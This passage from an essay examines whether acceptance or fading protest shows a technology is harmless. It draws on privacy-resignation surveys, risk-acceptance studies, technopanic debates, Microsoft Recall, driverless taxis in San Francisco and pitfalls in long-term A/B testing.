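The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, since fewer than half of Instagram's users put a negative value on it. Even for TikTok, 60% of users would rather have had everyone quit for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it, so some students may have wanted a break from the app more than its abolition. Bursztyn and colleagues also acknowledge that college students aren't representative of all users.

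Still, a good way to detect lock-in is to compare how much money people would ask for to quit a product by themselves with how much they would ask for if everyone quit together. People who simply like the product should want compensation in both cases. Those who are locked in should want it for quitting by themselves but want little or none if everyone quits, and some will offer to pay to have everyone quit together.

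Willingness to pay is more informative than a signature on a petition because it puts money behind the complaint. But it measures what people want rather than what the app does to them, so it doesn't prove harm.

### Giving up

Resigned users keep using a product although they object to it, because they think nothing they do will make a difference. Most research on this concerns personal data. Surveys repeatedly find that people dislike companies tracking them, but they keep handing over their data. Marketers usually infer that people have weighed what they give up and consider the discounts and services a fair exchange.

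Turow, Hennessy and Draper tested this explanation in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015) with a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. They counted people as resigned if they agreed with two statements, which were mixed in with others: that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and that they had "come to accept" having little. By this measure, 58% were resigned.

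Interviewers also asked whether people would let their supermarket collect information about all their grocery purchases in exchange for discounts, and 43% said yes. Of those, 57% were resigned and only 32% believed in such tradeoffs, even under a generous definition of belief. Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up their data are more likely to be resigned than satisfied with the bargain.

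That description is accurate, but it doesn't show that resignation made them accept. Resigned people made up almost the same share of those who took the deal as of the whole sample. The percentages imply that about 42% of resigned people accepted, compared with about 44% of everyone else, and the researchers found no statistical relationship between resignation and acceptance. The survey is good evidence that people can accept a deal without approving of it, but it is poor evidence about why they accept.

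Turow, Lelkes and colleagues repeated the questions with 2,014 adults in 2022 (*Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, 2023). They found that 74% were resigned and 47% accepted the supermarket's offer. Of those who accepted, 81% were resigned. These figures imply that about 51% of resigned people accepted the offer, compared with about 34% of the rest, a relationship that was absent in 2015.

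The 16-point rise in resignation over seven years may be at least partly due to changes in the survey. The second statement had changed from "come to accept" to "come to believe", which is easier to agree with for someone who hasn't accepted anything, and most people answered online instead of by telephone. People can also be resigned and still think the exchange is fair. Half of those who took the deal in 2022 believed in tradeoffs, so at least 31% of them must have been both resigned and believers.

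Stated approval doesn't always show whether people are content with a change or resigned to it, because believing that the change is inevitable may itself make them think better of it. Eliasson cites a study by Schade and Baum in which people were more positive about a road-pricing scheme if they thought it was certain to happen. Users may therefore start rating a product higher after its maker announces that a change is final, even though the product hasn't improved.

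Offering people an easy and effective way to refuse would be a better test. Contented users will mostly ignore it, while resigned users should take it up once they trust that it works. Locked-in users may still hesitate if refusing would cut them off from their friends. The same person can be both locked in and resigned. Turow and colleagues' 2015 account of resignation included people who felt trapped because their friends were on Facebook and Instagram, as well as people who needed a loyalty card to get good prices.

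### Starr's argument from what society tolerates

In a 1969 paper, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a formal method for treating acceptance as evidence. He used accident statistics to estimate how much risk the public would accept from a technology. The method assumes that society has already settled on a tolerable balance between deaths and benefits for familiar activities. If so, planners can infer society's preferences from the records of those activities and use them to judge new technologies. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

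Starr drew three conclusions, which Otway and Cohen (1975) quote in *Revealed Preferences*. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of a sport, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk of death from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick for judging other risks. And the risk that people would accept seemed to grow roughly with the cube of the benefit:

**acceptable risk ∝ benefit³**

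The symbol means "is proportional to". Under this rule, people would put up with eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data. For voluntary activities, they found that accepted risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, instead of 3. For involuntary activities the power was about 6, after they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Doubling the benefit would therefore justify about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve was now fitted to only three points. It also crossed the voluntary curve, so no single ratio such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them.

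The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method, based on utility companies' sales, gave at most about $100. With so few points on the graph, moving one could change the whole curve. Otway and Cohen also noted that Starr had attached proper warnings to the results, which other people had left out.

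Better data wouldn't have solved the underlying problem, because accident records show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was when they accepted it. Leaded petrol was on sale for about fifty years before the evidence against it had much effect. During that time, Starr's method would have counted the public's exposure as a risk that society had chosen to accept. Otway and Cohen also questioned whether past choices can guide a society that technology is rapidly changing.

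#### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues directly asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about 30 familiar activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some rated the risks and others the benefits. All then judged whether each item's current risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be.

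Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, report that only 40% of participants' judgments were "acceptable". In 50% the participants wanted the item to be safer, and in 10% they thought it could be riskier. Most answers should have been "acceptable" if society had already reached a balance that people were happy with. American society tolerated all of these items at the time, so toleration clearly did not mean approval, at least for this small and rather environmentally minded group.

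The study also gave Starr some support. Once the researchers adjusted each risk to the level they found participants considered acceptable, participants allowed somewhat more risk for activities with greater benefits. The correlations were weak to moderate (0.31 and 0.42).

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The share of judgments calling for more safety had fallen to 25.8%, and the share of "acceptable" judgments had risen to 66.4%. This protest had also faded, and Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the activities had become safer. For example, the share of Americans who smoked fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011. But the two groups of participants were different, and standards may have changed as well.

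Asking people directly can still leave their reasons unclear. The 2013 participants considered handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, but on average they judged the current level of risk to be about right. Some may have thought the danger was worth it, while others may have stopped expecting anything to change. We can't distinguish these two groups by their answers to a question about acceptable risk.

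### When acceptance is good evidence

Starr's inference works best when people know the risk, can refuse it, and bear its harms themselves. Mountain climbing comes close to meeting these conditions. The 2013 participants rated 30 risks on scales from 1 to 7, where 1 meant fully voluntary or precisely known to the people exposed. Climbing scored 1.6 for voluntariness and 1.7 for knowledge, and the harm falls mostly on the climber. Nuclear power scored 5.1 and 3.6. Food colouring had the worst knowledge score, 5.0, so eating it is weak evidence that people have accepted whatever risk it carries.

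Even a little knowledge can change people's decisions. In the 2015 survey, 43% accepted the supermarket's discounts when they heard only that it would collect information about their purchases. When interviewers added that the store would use the data to guess their racial or ethnic background, 19% accepted. Many of the original 43% had not agreed to that use of their data. In 2022, 77% of Americans failed a true-or-false test of basic facts about online data collection, answering no more than 9 of 17 questions correctly.

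Users also need to be able to refuse in practice. A student who could give up TikTok only by losing touch with the rest of the campus was formally free to quit, but much less free than someone deciding whether to climb a mountain.

TikTok's costs also fall on people who don't use it. In the experiment, 83% of students who didn't use it would have paid something to have everyone on campus deactivate it. Records of the app's use would not have included these students.

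When all three conditions hold, acceptance shows that people consider the risk worth taking, though it may still be large, as it is for mountain climbers.

Stockholm's charge met the conditions better than most changes do. Drivers knew what they were paying, and the city's voters could have abolished the charge after trying it for several months. Commuters from outside the city had less say. Some surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, but these had no legal force. Across all the referendums, including the city's, a majority of votes opposed the charge. That total overstates the opposition, because the only surrounding municipalities that voted were those where polls already showed a majority against the charge.

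## Judging the complaint: its content, its source and its evidence

People get used to harmful products as well as harmless ones, so the complaint itself may be a better guide to harm than whether the protest fades. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take early complaints. Some cite the many past fears that now look silly and advise discounting new ones. Others treat resistance as information that project managers can't easily get otherwise.

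### The case for discounting early fear

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported on a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Hardly anyone worries about radio drama now, and many parents would be delighted if their children gave up their phones for it. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this and similar episodes to describe a cycle with four stages:

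1. Panic creation: a new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and people blame it for some trend that already worries them.
2. Political outsourcing: politicians win attention by taking up the worry, then leave scientists to find the answer.
3. Wheel reinvention: scientists ask the same broad questions they asked about the last technology, because they have no theory that carries over from one to the next.
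4. No progress and a new panic: the evidence comes too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology appears, and the worry moves on to that.

Orben mainly criticises how researchers and politicians respond to fears of new technology, and does not show that the fears are groundless. In Orben's account, evidence never settled the worries about radio, comics or television. People simply found something newer to worry about, so the end of the radio panic is no better evidence that radio was harmless than the end of any other protest. Feifer, in *This One Question Predicts How You Feel About New Technology*, nevertheless praises Orben's work alongside the claim that such fears are "almost never realized".

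Orben also wants researchers to spot harmful technologies quickly, because a technology becomes hard to change once everyday life depends on it. That is a reason to examine early complaints sooner. Nearly all the examples are about children and entertainment, so they offer little guidance on a complaint like the one against leaded petrol, where doctors already knew the substance was poisonous.

Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, is more dismissive of the fears themselves. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technology, especially when young people use it. Its main element is "threat inflation", or making a danger sound worse than a disinterested analysis would justify.

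Thierer takes violent video games as an example and finds four weak points in the usual argument for restricting them. The evidence that games cause violence may be poor. Something else, such as a child's upbringing, may explain the violence. Children don't all react the same way. And even if games affect some children, there may be milder remedies than a ban.

These are good points to raise about any alarm, but calling one a "technopanic" assumes the answers. Nobody can know that a threat is inflated until somebody has done the disinterested analysis. Thierer also applies the standard unevenly. Thierer cites falling rates of youth crime, drug abuse and suicide as evidence that the internet hadn't caused greater problems than earlier technologies. Those are correlations too, and something else may have pushed the rates down.

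Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation, offered a more sympathetic explanation in the 2016 book *Innovation and Its Enemies*. Juma argued that people resist a technology mostly because they expect to lose income, identity or power, not merely because it is new. American dairy farmers fought margarine, and in 1942 members of the American musicians' union stopped making records because recorded music was replacing live players.

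A complaint can be true even when the person making it expects to lose from the technology. A musician who lost work to a jukebox was harmed, even if listeners were better off. It helps to judge the parts of a complaint separately. Dairy farmers were credible when they said margarine would reduce their sales, but much less credible when they warned others that it was unhealthy.

### An experiment on newness

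The best way to test whether people dislike newness itself is to change only a technology's apparent age. Smiley and Fisher (2022) did this in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* with aerogel, an ultralight material that few people have heard of. They told some participants that it was invented 15 years before their birth, and others that it was invented 15 years after. Participants then rated its impact on society from −3 to 3. Those who thought aerogel was older than they were rated it higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

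Aerogel's actual risks were the same in both groups, so they can't explain the difference. Smiley and Fisher attribute the difference to status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. They argue that people forget technology "can bring about change without bringing about harm".

The effect may be smaller than the original study found. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with 396 people and found average ratings of 1.15 and 1.04, a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. The original result could still be right, because Wu's margin of error runs from slightly below zero to 0.30, which includes the original 0.25, and a study of that size would miss a true effect of 0.25 about three times in ten. The bias, if it exists for a product like aerogel, is probably small.

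In three further studies, Smiley and Fisher found that people's age when a real technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. This finding is more relevant to actual protests but harder to interpret, because people who remember life before a technology also know more about what it replaced. Someone born in 1905 could remember children playing in American streets before cars took over. If that person disliked cars more than their grandchildren did, this knowledge may explain some of the difference.

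Even a strong bias against newness wouldn't make protest useless as a signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specific faults provoke a backlash against 40% of harmful changes and 10% of harmless ones. Then suppose that newness alone gives every change a separate 30% chance of a backlash:

| Cause of backlash | Harmful changes | Harmless changes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specific faults only** | 40% | 10% | 4 |
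| **Specific faults or newness** | 58% | 37% | 1.6 |

A backlash is now much weaker evidence, but it still points the right way. Someone who could separate complaints about faults from complaints about newness would recover most of the original information.

### Resistance as pain

The social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to New Technology*, compares resistance to acute pain. Pain makes people notice a part of the body, judge what they are doing and change it. Resistance can likewise alert a project's managers to a problem, give them an evaluation of their plans and push them to change those plans.

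Bauer thinks resistance, like pain, is a more reliable sign that something needs to change than of what is causing the problem. A runner with a sore knee has good reason to stop, but the cause may be the knee, the hip or the shoes. Similarly, users who are furious about a new menu may actually be reacting to slow software, poor training or a manager who never consulted them.

Bauer's *Resistance to change* describes a three-year case study of office automation in which staff resistance drew managers' attention to faults in the hardware, the software and the organisation, and general scepticism turned into "critical acceptance". The study shows that early objectors can become users even when their complaints were valid. It had no similar office without resistance for comparison, so it can't show that the complaints produced a better system.

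Bauer also observes that innovators tend to attribute resistance to defects in the people who resist, such as ignorance or irrationality. People blame resistance when a project fails, but don't credit it for improving one that succeeds. This is a useful corrective to talk of technopanics, because the histories that make old fears look silly usually describe the finished product, which the people who feared it may have helped to make safer.

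But Bauer's approach has the opposite bias. It assumes that resistance is normally useful, which makes it possible to find a lesson in any protest. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they feared autism did reveal something about trust in health officials, but their refusal was not evidence that the vaccine causes autism.

The strength of resistance can also be a poor measure of how likely a technology is to hurt people. In Bauer's opening chapter, which compares three technologies, resistance is strongest against nuclear power and weakest against computers. Yet Bauer thought people were probably more likely to get a repetitive strain injury from a keyboard than to be contaminated by nuclear fallout. The extra alarm about nuclear power may be partly justified, since it could cause a larger disaster.

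The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Orben, Thierer, Juma, and Smiley and Fisher offer reasons why people might protest against harmless technologies, and Bauer explains how protest can reveal real faults. None of them counted how often each happens, so we can't use their work to estimate how likely a new complaint is to be justified before reading it.

### Questions to put to a complaint

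The most useful thing to know about a complaint is whether it names a mechanism that somebody can check. Orben advises researchers to specify which use of a technology they mean, which people it affects, over what period and by how much, and to consider whether cause and effect might run the other way. The same advice applies to complaints. For example, researchers could test within weeks whether autoplay keeps 13-year-olds awake after midnight on school nights, but the claim that social media is ruining teenagers is almost impossible to test.

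A complaint can be checkable and still be false, like the claim that fluoridated water causes cancer. Critics can also be right before they can explain exactly how a technology causes harm. A clear mechanism is useful mainly because it lets people find out whether a complaint is true before millions depend on the product.

Critics sometimes test their complaints themselves, which can produce far better evidence than a petition. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to get rid of algorithms, from exam-grading systems to police facial recognition. When Missouri proposed an algorithm for allocating home care, legal aid groups and outside researchers worked with nurses to assess 1,200 patients and estimate the algorithm's effects.

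What the objector is in a position to know also matters. Scientists had the best record in Mazur's collection of health warnings. Bauer notes that the campaign against nuclear power gained strength once physicists began voicing doubts, though this shows only that experts are persuasive.

People without scientific training can also have relevant knowledge. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and nobody in the state government could explain the cut to one of them. That person could report the lost hours and their effect on daily life without knowing anything about software, but would have been a weaker source on whether the formula was biased across the state.

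An owner's first denial of a complaint deserves little weight, at least when the owner hasn't investigated it. In 2023 an Instagram user reported that a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association had given harmful advice. One of the association's vice-presidents publicly accused the user of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it. Johnson and colleagues found denials followed by retractions in many of their cases.

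Some people object more to having a technology imposed on them than to the technology itself. Bauer describes the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, as opponents of a particular way of using machines. The removal of choice seems to have provoked objections in the GPT-4o protest too. Giving people an easy way to refuse can expose resignation, and it can also help identify this kind of objection. If the objectors take that option and stop complaining, they were probably protesting against the compulsion, or at least they now have protection from whatever they feared.

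A complaint about being forced to use a product can be entirely justified and still be weak evidence that the product harms anyone. Objections to how a system was introduced are harder to separate from evidence of harm when its owner has kept it secret. Pittsburgh tested a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before the public learned of it. Residents could reasonably object to the secrecy, which had also kept them from finding out whether the algorithm was hurting people.

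Complaints from bystanders deserve particular attention because usage figures don't count bystanders. But bystanders can have interests of their own. A taxi driver who warns that driverless cars are dangerous may be right, but would have a reason to oppose them even if they were safe.

Johnson and colleagues found that owners or authorities had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms. That share doesn't measure how often complaints are correct, because the researchers selected campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful and preferred cases with plenty of public documents. They also found that owners responded faster to criticism that had spread widely online, so owners may abandon an algorithm as much because of the publicity as because of the strength of the evidence.

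### Microsoft Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets users search what they have seen. It drew a general objection, that people didn't want their computers recording them, and a specific one, that an intruder could steal the recordings.

The security researcher Alexander Hagenah backed up the specific objection with a program called TotalRecall, which extracted the contents of Recall's database. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, the database wasn't encrypted. Anyone with a suitable computer could run the program and see whether Hagenah was right, without knowing how many people were angry or why.

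Microsoft withdrew Recall from its planned June launch. According to a timeline by the blogger Voss, the company missed a second date in October, gave testers a redesigned version in November and made it generally available in April 2025. The new version encrypts the stored data, requires users to sign in with Windows Hello, tries to filter out sensitive material such as financial information, and is off by default (Tech Newsday's *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*).

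Encryption addressed Hagenah's complaint, and turning Recall off by default addressed the complaint that it was imposed on users. Neither change gave bystanders a choice. Their private messages to a Recall user may still appear in that user's screenshots.

In 2026 Hagenah released a second program, TotalRecall Reloaded, which could extract data from the redesigned version. After the user signs in, Recall passes readable data to another process that lacks the same protection, and the program collects the data there without breaking the encryption. daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* reports that the program works without administrator rights and that another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, confirmed the problem. The OECD recorded the finding in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User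 Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026).

Microsoft investigated and replied that Hagenah's method did "not represent a bypass of a security boundary". It added that access times out and that other protections limit malicious queries, according to PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*.

The remaining disagreement is more about what Recall ought to prevent than about what the program does. Microsoft's position makes some sense, because malicious software running under a person's own account can already do a lot of damage. But Recall gives that software a searchable record of things the person may never have chosen to save, including messages and web pages. When a complaint describes a clear mechanism, people can settle the technical facts and still disagree about which risks are acceptable.

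Hagenah's programs show that theft is possible, but they don't show that thieves have used the method. A lack of known victims would be only modestly reassuring, since fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run Recall, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. People whose data had been stolen might also never learn how it happened.

The general objection has outlasted the redesign. Microsoft is now testing Project Pantheon, which saves only what users select instead of recording their screens automatically (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reports that some people still dislike the idea of a more restrained alternative to Recall. Better encryption won't satisfy someone who never wanted the feature, and that person's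 dislike isn't evidence that the encryption is weak.

### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

Two companies, Cruise and Waymo, were running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned Waymo. Activists disabled both companies' cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and city officials objected to the expansion of both. By August the fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year of driverless cars getting in its way. California's Public Utilities Commission nevertheless voted 3–1 that month to let both companies charge for rides around the clock.

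The firefighters' complaint was strong because they were bystanders, they had seen the problem themselves, and anyone could compare their logs with the companies' records. But the complaint applied to the whole industry and couldn't show which company was more likely to hurt someone.

Cruise's and Waymo's published statistics didn't distinguish the two companies either. Cruise reported in 2023 that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles, and Waymo's early figures were also favourable. Neither company had driven nearly enough to measure its rate of fatal crashes. US traffic crashes kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles driven, and each company had driven fewer than 10 million miles without a person at the wheel.

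On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and failed to recognise that she was under the car.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day but didn't tell them about the dragging. They relied on a video to show it, but Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a poor internet connection may have interfered with the playback. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. In November 2024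 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and a month later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service.

Waymo kept its permits, opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and expanded to other cities. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

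The comparison uses crashes per million miles. Kusano and colleagues calculated the rate for human drivers from police records and traffic data for ordinary streets in the same areas. They adjusted it for unreported crashes and because Waymo tends to drive in busier parts of town. They counted crashes regardless of fault, so the company could not leave any out by blaming another driver.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Serious crashes are also so rare that the 85% figure is uncertain. Insurance records provide a partial check. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims.

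These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than average human drivers, but they came too late to help anyone choose between Waymo and Cruise in the summer of 2023. The evidence that eventually distinguished the two companies was a crash video, an engineering analysis of one car's mistake, and a record of what Cruise had told regulators, none of which depended on how many people had protested.

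Support for driverless taxis among San Francisco voters rose as Waymo expanded, from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group that favours them. The motoring organisation AAA found that the share of Americans afraid of self-driving vehicles rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the Cruise crash, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. San Franciscans had more chance to see the cars working, and by 2025 Cruise, the company with the worst record, had gone. The polls can't show how much each of these affected opinion.

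Waymo's low injury rate is also not evidence against the complaint that its cars block streets. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and held up traffic. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had complained repeatedly and had video from the buses' cameras.

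## Measuring acceptance in a product trial

Complaints come only from people who choose to complain. A company can get a more representative picture from an A/B test, in which it gives a change to some users, chosen at random, and compares them with the rest. After a workshop with 26 experts from industry and universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year.

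### From user reaction to release decision

A simple A/B test has four steps:

1. The company chooses a measure, such as the share of users who come back the following week, and decides how long the test will last.
2. A computer randomly assigns each user to group A, which keeps the old version, or group B, which gets the new one.
3. Analysts compare the two groups and work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.
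4. Managers release the change if group B did better by a convincing margin, and otherwise alter it or drop it.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because holidays, news and rival products affect both groups alike. Facebook had no comparison group when it gave everyone the News Feed at once in 2006.

Suppose each group has 100,000 people, and 40.0% of group A and 40.6% of group B come back the following week. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the company would probably release the change. With only 10,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 1.4 points, and the company couldn't tell whether the same difference was due to the change or to chance.

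Tests that inform a release typically run for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Managers usually care about effects over the next year, and they often use the test result as a proxy for the unobserved long-term effect. They also weigh costs and benefits that the test didn't measure.

### Novelty and unfamiliarity

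Early use can rise because a change makes people curious or confuses them. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft test on the msn.com homepage that replaced a button for the webmail site Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%.

But the increase shrank rapidly day by day. The researchers think people kept clicking because they expected to reach Outlook.com, and may have tried the neighbouring button to see whether it had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more people. In another test, a bug showed users a blank page, and page views rose sharply because people kept reloading it.

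Use can instead fall at first and recover later if people dislike an unfamiliar design or need time to learn it. A short test then makes the change look worse than it is. This pattern may partly explain why use of Snapchat fell after its 2018 redesign, though Snap also reversed some of the changes before use recovered.

An early fall in use doesn't always mean that people dislike a change. Microsoft tested a special page that told people about new features when they first opened an updated app. Views of the app's regular page were 5% lower in the first three days, but by the third week the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The early fall probably occurred because people had seen the special page first.

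Analysts can look for both patterns by plotting the difference between the groups against how long people have had the new version. Novelty is a likely cause if an early advantage shrinks, while a shrinking disadvantage may mean that people are getting used to the change. At Pinterest, a change to badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the early result exaggerated a real gain. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that such effects were common, but disagreed about how often the effects would change a decision.

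### People who leave

A company can also fool itself by averaging only over the people who are still there. In this invented example, a music app tests a new version on 10,000 people and keeps 10,000 others on the old one:

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Week one: people still using the app** | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| **Week one: weekly hours per active user** | 5.0 | 5.5 | +10% |
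| **Month six: people still using the app** | 8,000 | 6,500 | −19% |
| **Month six: weekly hours per active user** | 5.0 | 5.6 | +12% |
| **Month six: weekly hours per person assigned** | 4.0 | 3.6 | −9% |

After a week, the new version looks like a success. After six months, it has caused 1,500 extra people to leave and reduced total listening by 9%, yet average listening per active user looks even better than it did after a week. That average could rise even if nobody listened longer. If the extra people who left would have listened for 2.4 hours a week, removing them would raise it from 5.0 to 5.6 hours.

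Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, simulated a similar problem with advertisements between streams. They took two weeks of real click records from 41,768 users and added two invented effects, a burst of extra clicks that faded and a rise in the number of people leaving. Clicks clearly rose in the first week. The estimated long-term effect per remaining user was almost zero, but users' total value fell once the researchers counted those who had left. The simulation shows how the mistake can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens.

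The usual remedy is to keep everyone in the calculation and count zero hours or clicks for people who have left. That doesn't work for satisfaction, because a person who no longer opens the app hasn't rated it zero. The company would have to find those people and ask them.

### Slow learning

Some reactions take months to form. Someone who clicks on a few useless advertisements may gradually learn to ignore advertisements. Google researchers called this "ads blindness". It was hard to measure because changing the number of advertisements also had a much larger immediate effect on clicks, which varied with the season and with other updates.

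In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated the two effects by adding a second stage. The groups first got different versions, usually for about three months. Then both got the same version while the researchers kept comparing them. Any difference in the second stage had to come from what people had experienced in the first.

**difference during the trial = immediate effect + learned effect**

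**difference once both groups get the same version = learned effect**

Suppose that, at the end of a trial, people shown extra advertisements click 4% more than the others. Both groups then see the normal number, and the people who used to see extra ones click 3% less than the others. The learned effect is −3 points, so the immediate effect was about +7. The trial alone would show the 4% gain, but not that learning had already removed almost half of the original gain.

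This method produces a result only after the trial ends, so the Google team added another comparison. Each day they showed the new version to a fresh random group of people who normally saw the old one, and compared them with people who had been seeing the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same version on the same day and differed only in how much they had seen it before.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) used this method to follow 10 changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. People's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked, measured by how relevant each advertisement was and how good the page it linked to was.

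Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the change benefited both users and the business. The evidence that users learned to click less is strong. The claim that users benefited is plausible, but the experiments mainly tracked clicks, and a person who ignores advertisements isn't necessarily worse off.

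Sadeghi and colleagues proposed a simpler calculation that needs no second stage. It measures how much the gap between the groups has changed since the start:

**learned effect = (B later − B at first) − (A later − A at first)**

With this method, the gap can change for reasons other than learning. If the new version is especially useful at Christmas, for example, the seasonal effect will be counted as learning. Both methods are also less reliable when people clear their browser's cookies, the small files a website uses to identify which group they are in.

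#### Facebook's notifications

Facebook ran an experiment for more than a year in which it sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant to them. Their time on Facebook fell at first. After a year, it was higher than that of users who still got every notification, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Meta's own analysts reported in 2022 that satisfaction had also risen.

A company that judged this change by its first results would probably have rejected it. The experiment doesn't show why use recovered, but people may have begun to trust notifications once most of them were worth opening.

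### How often early results mislead

Reversals like this seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers looked for a test in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction, and couldn't find one.

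This is reassuring for routine changes, but two months is still a short time. Companies also tend to stop tests that are going very badly, so they have less long-term data on bad changes than on good ones. If 5% of decisions came out differently, a company running 10,000 tests a year would have 500 such decisions.

Several of the known exceptions involve the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some of the rules that limited clickbait and similar material for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube showed some users fewer "trashy" videos. Their watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than the comparison group's. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into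 refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

In all these cases, people eventually noticed that the product was worse or better and changed how much they used it. Long tests are much less useful for harms that users never connect with the product, as with the children in the shoe shops. Long tests can also miss harm to bystanders, because the people in someone else's pictures may not be in either group.

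### When users change what they ask

Chatbots are harder to test than buttons because people may ask a better chatbot harder questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that write emails. Both produce a usable routine email 90% of the time. For difficult emails, the older model succeeds 30% of the time and the newer one 70%, so the newer model is at least as good at both kinds.

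The newer model's routine emails are also much more likely to be excellent, which encourages people to trust it with difficult ones. If 100 people try each model, 90 in each group make a second request. With the newer model, 80 of those requests are difficult, compared with 10 for the older model. The newer model therefore succeeds on 72% of second requests and the older one on 83%, so an A/B test based on the overall success rate would favour the older model, even though it is worse.

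Running both models on the same set of requests avoids this problem, but it can't show how people will behave once they have the new model. Li recommends reporting results separately for important kinds of task. This would also expose a model that raised its score by steering people towards easy requests.

A short test can miss real improvements too. People who learned that last year's model was bad at legal questions may not ask the new one any, so the test will contain hardly any legal questions on which the new model could do better.

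### What people use and what they say they want

Even a perfect test lasting several years could show only the effect on what the company chose to measure. Many platforms rely heavily on engagement, such as clicks, time spent and return visits, but people can spend more time with something without wanting more of it.

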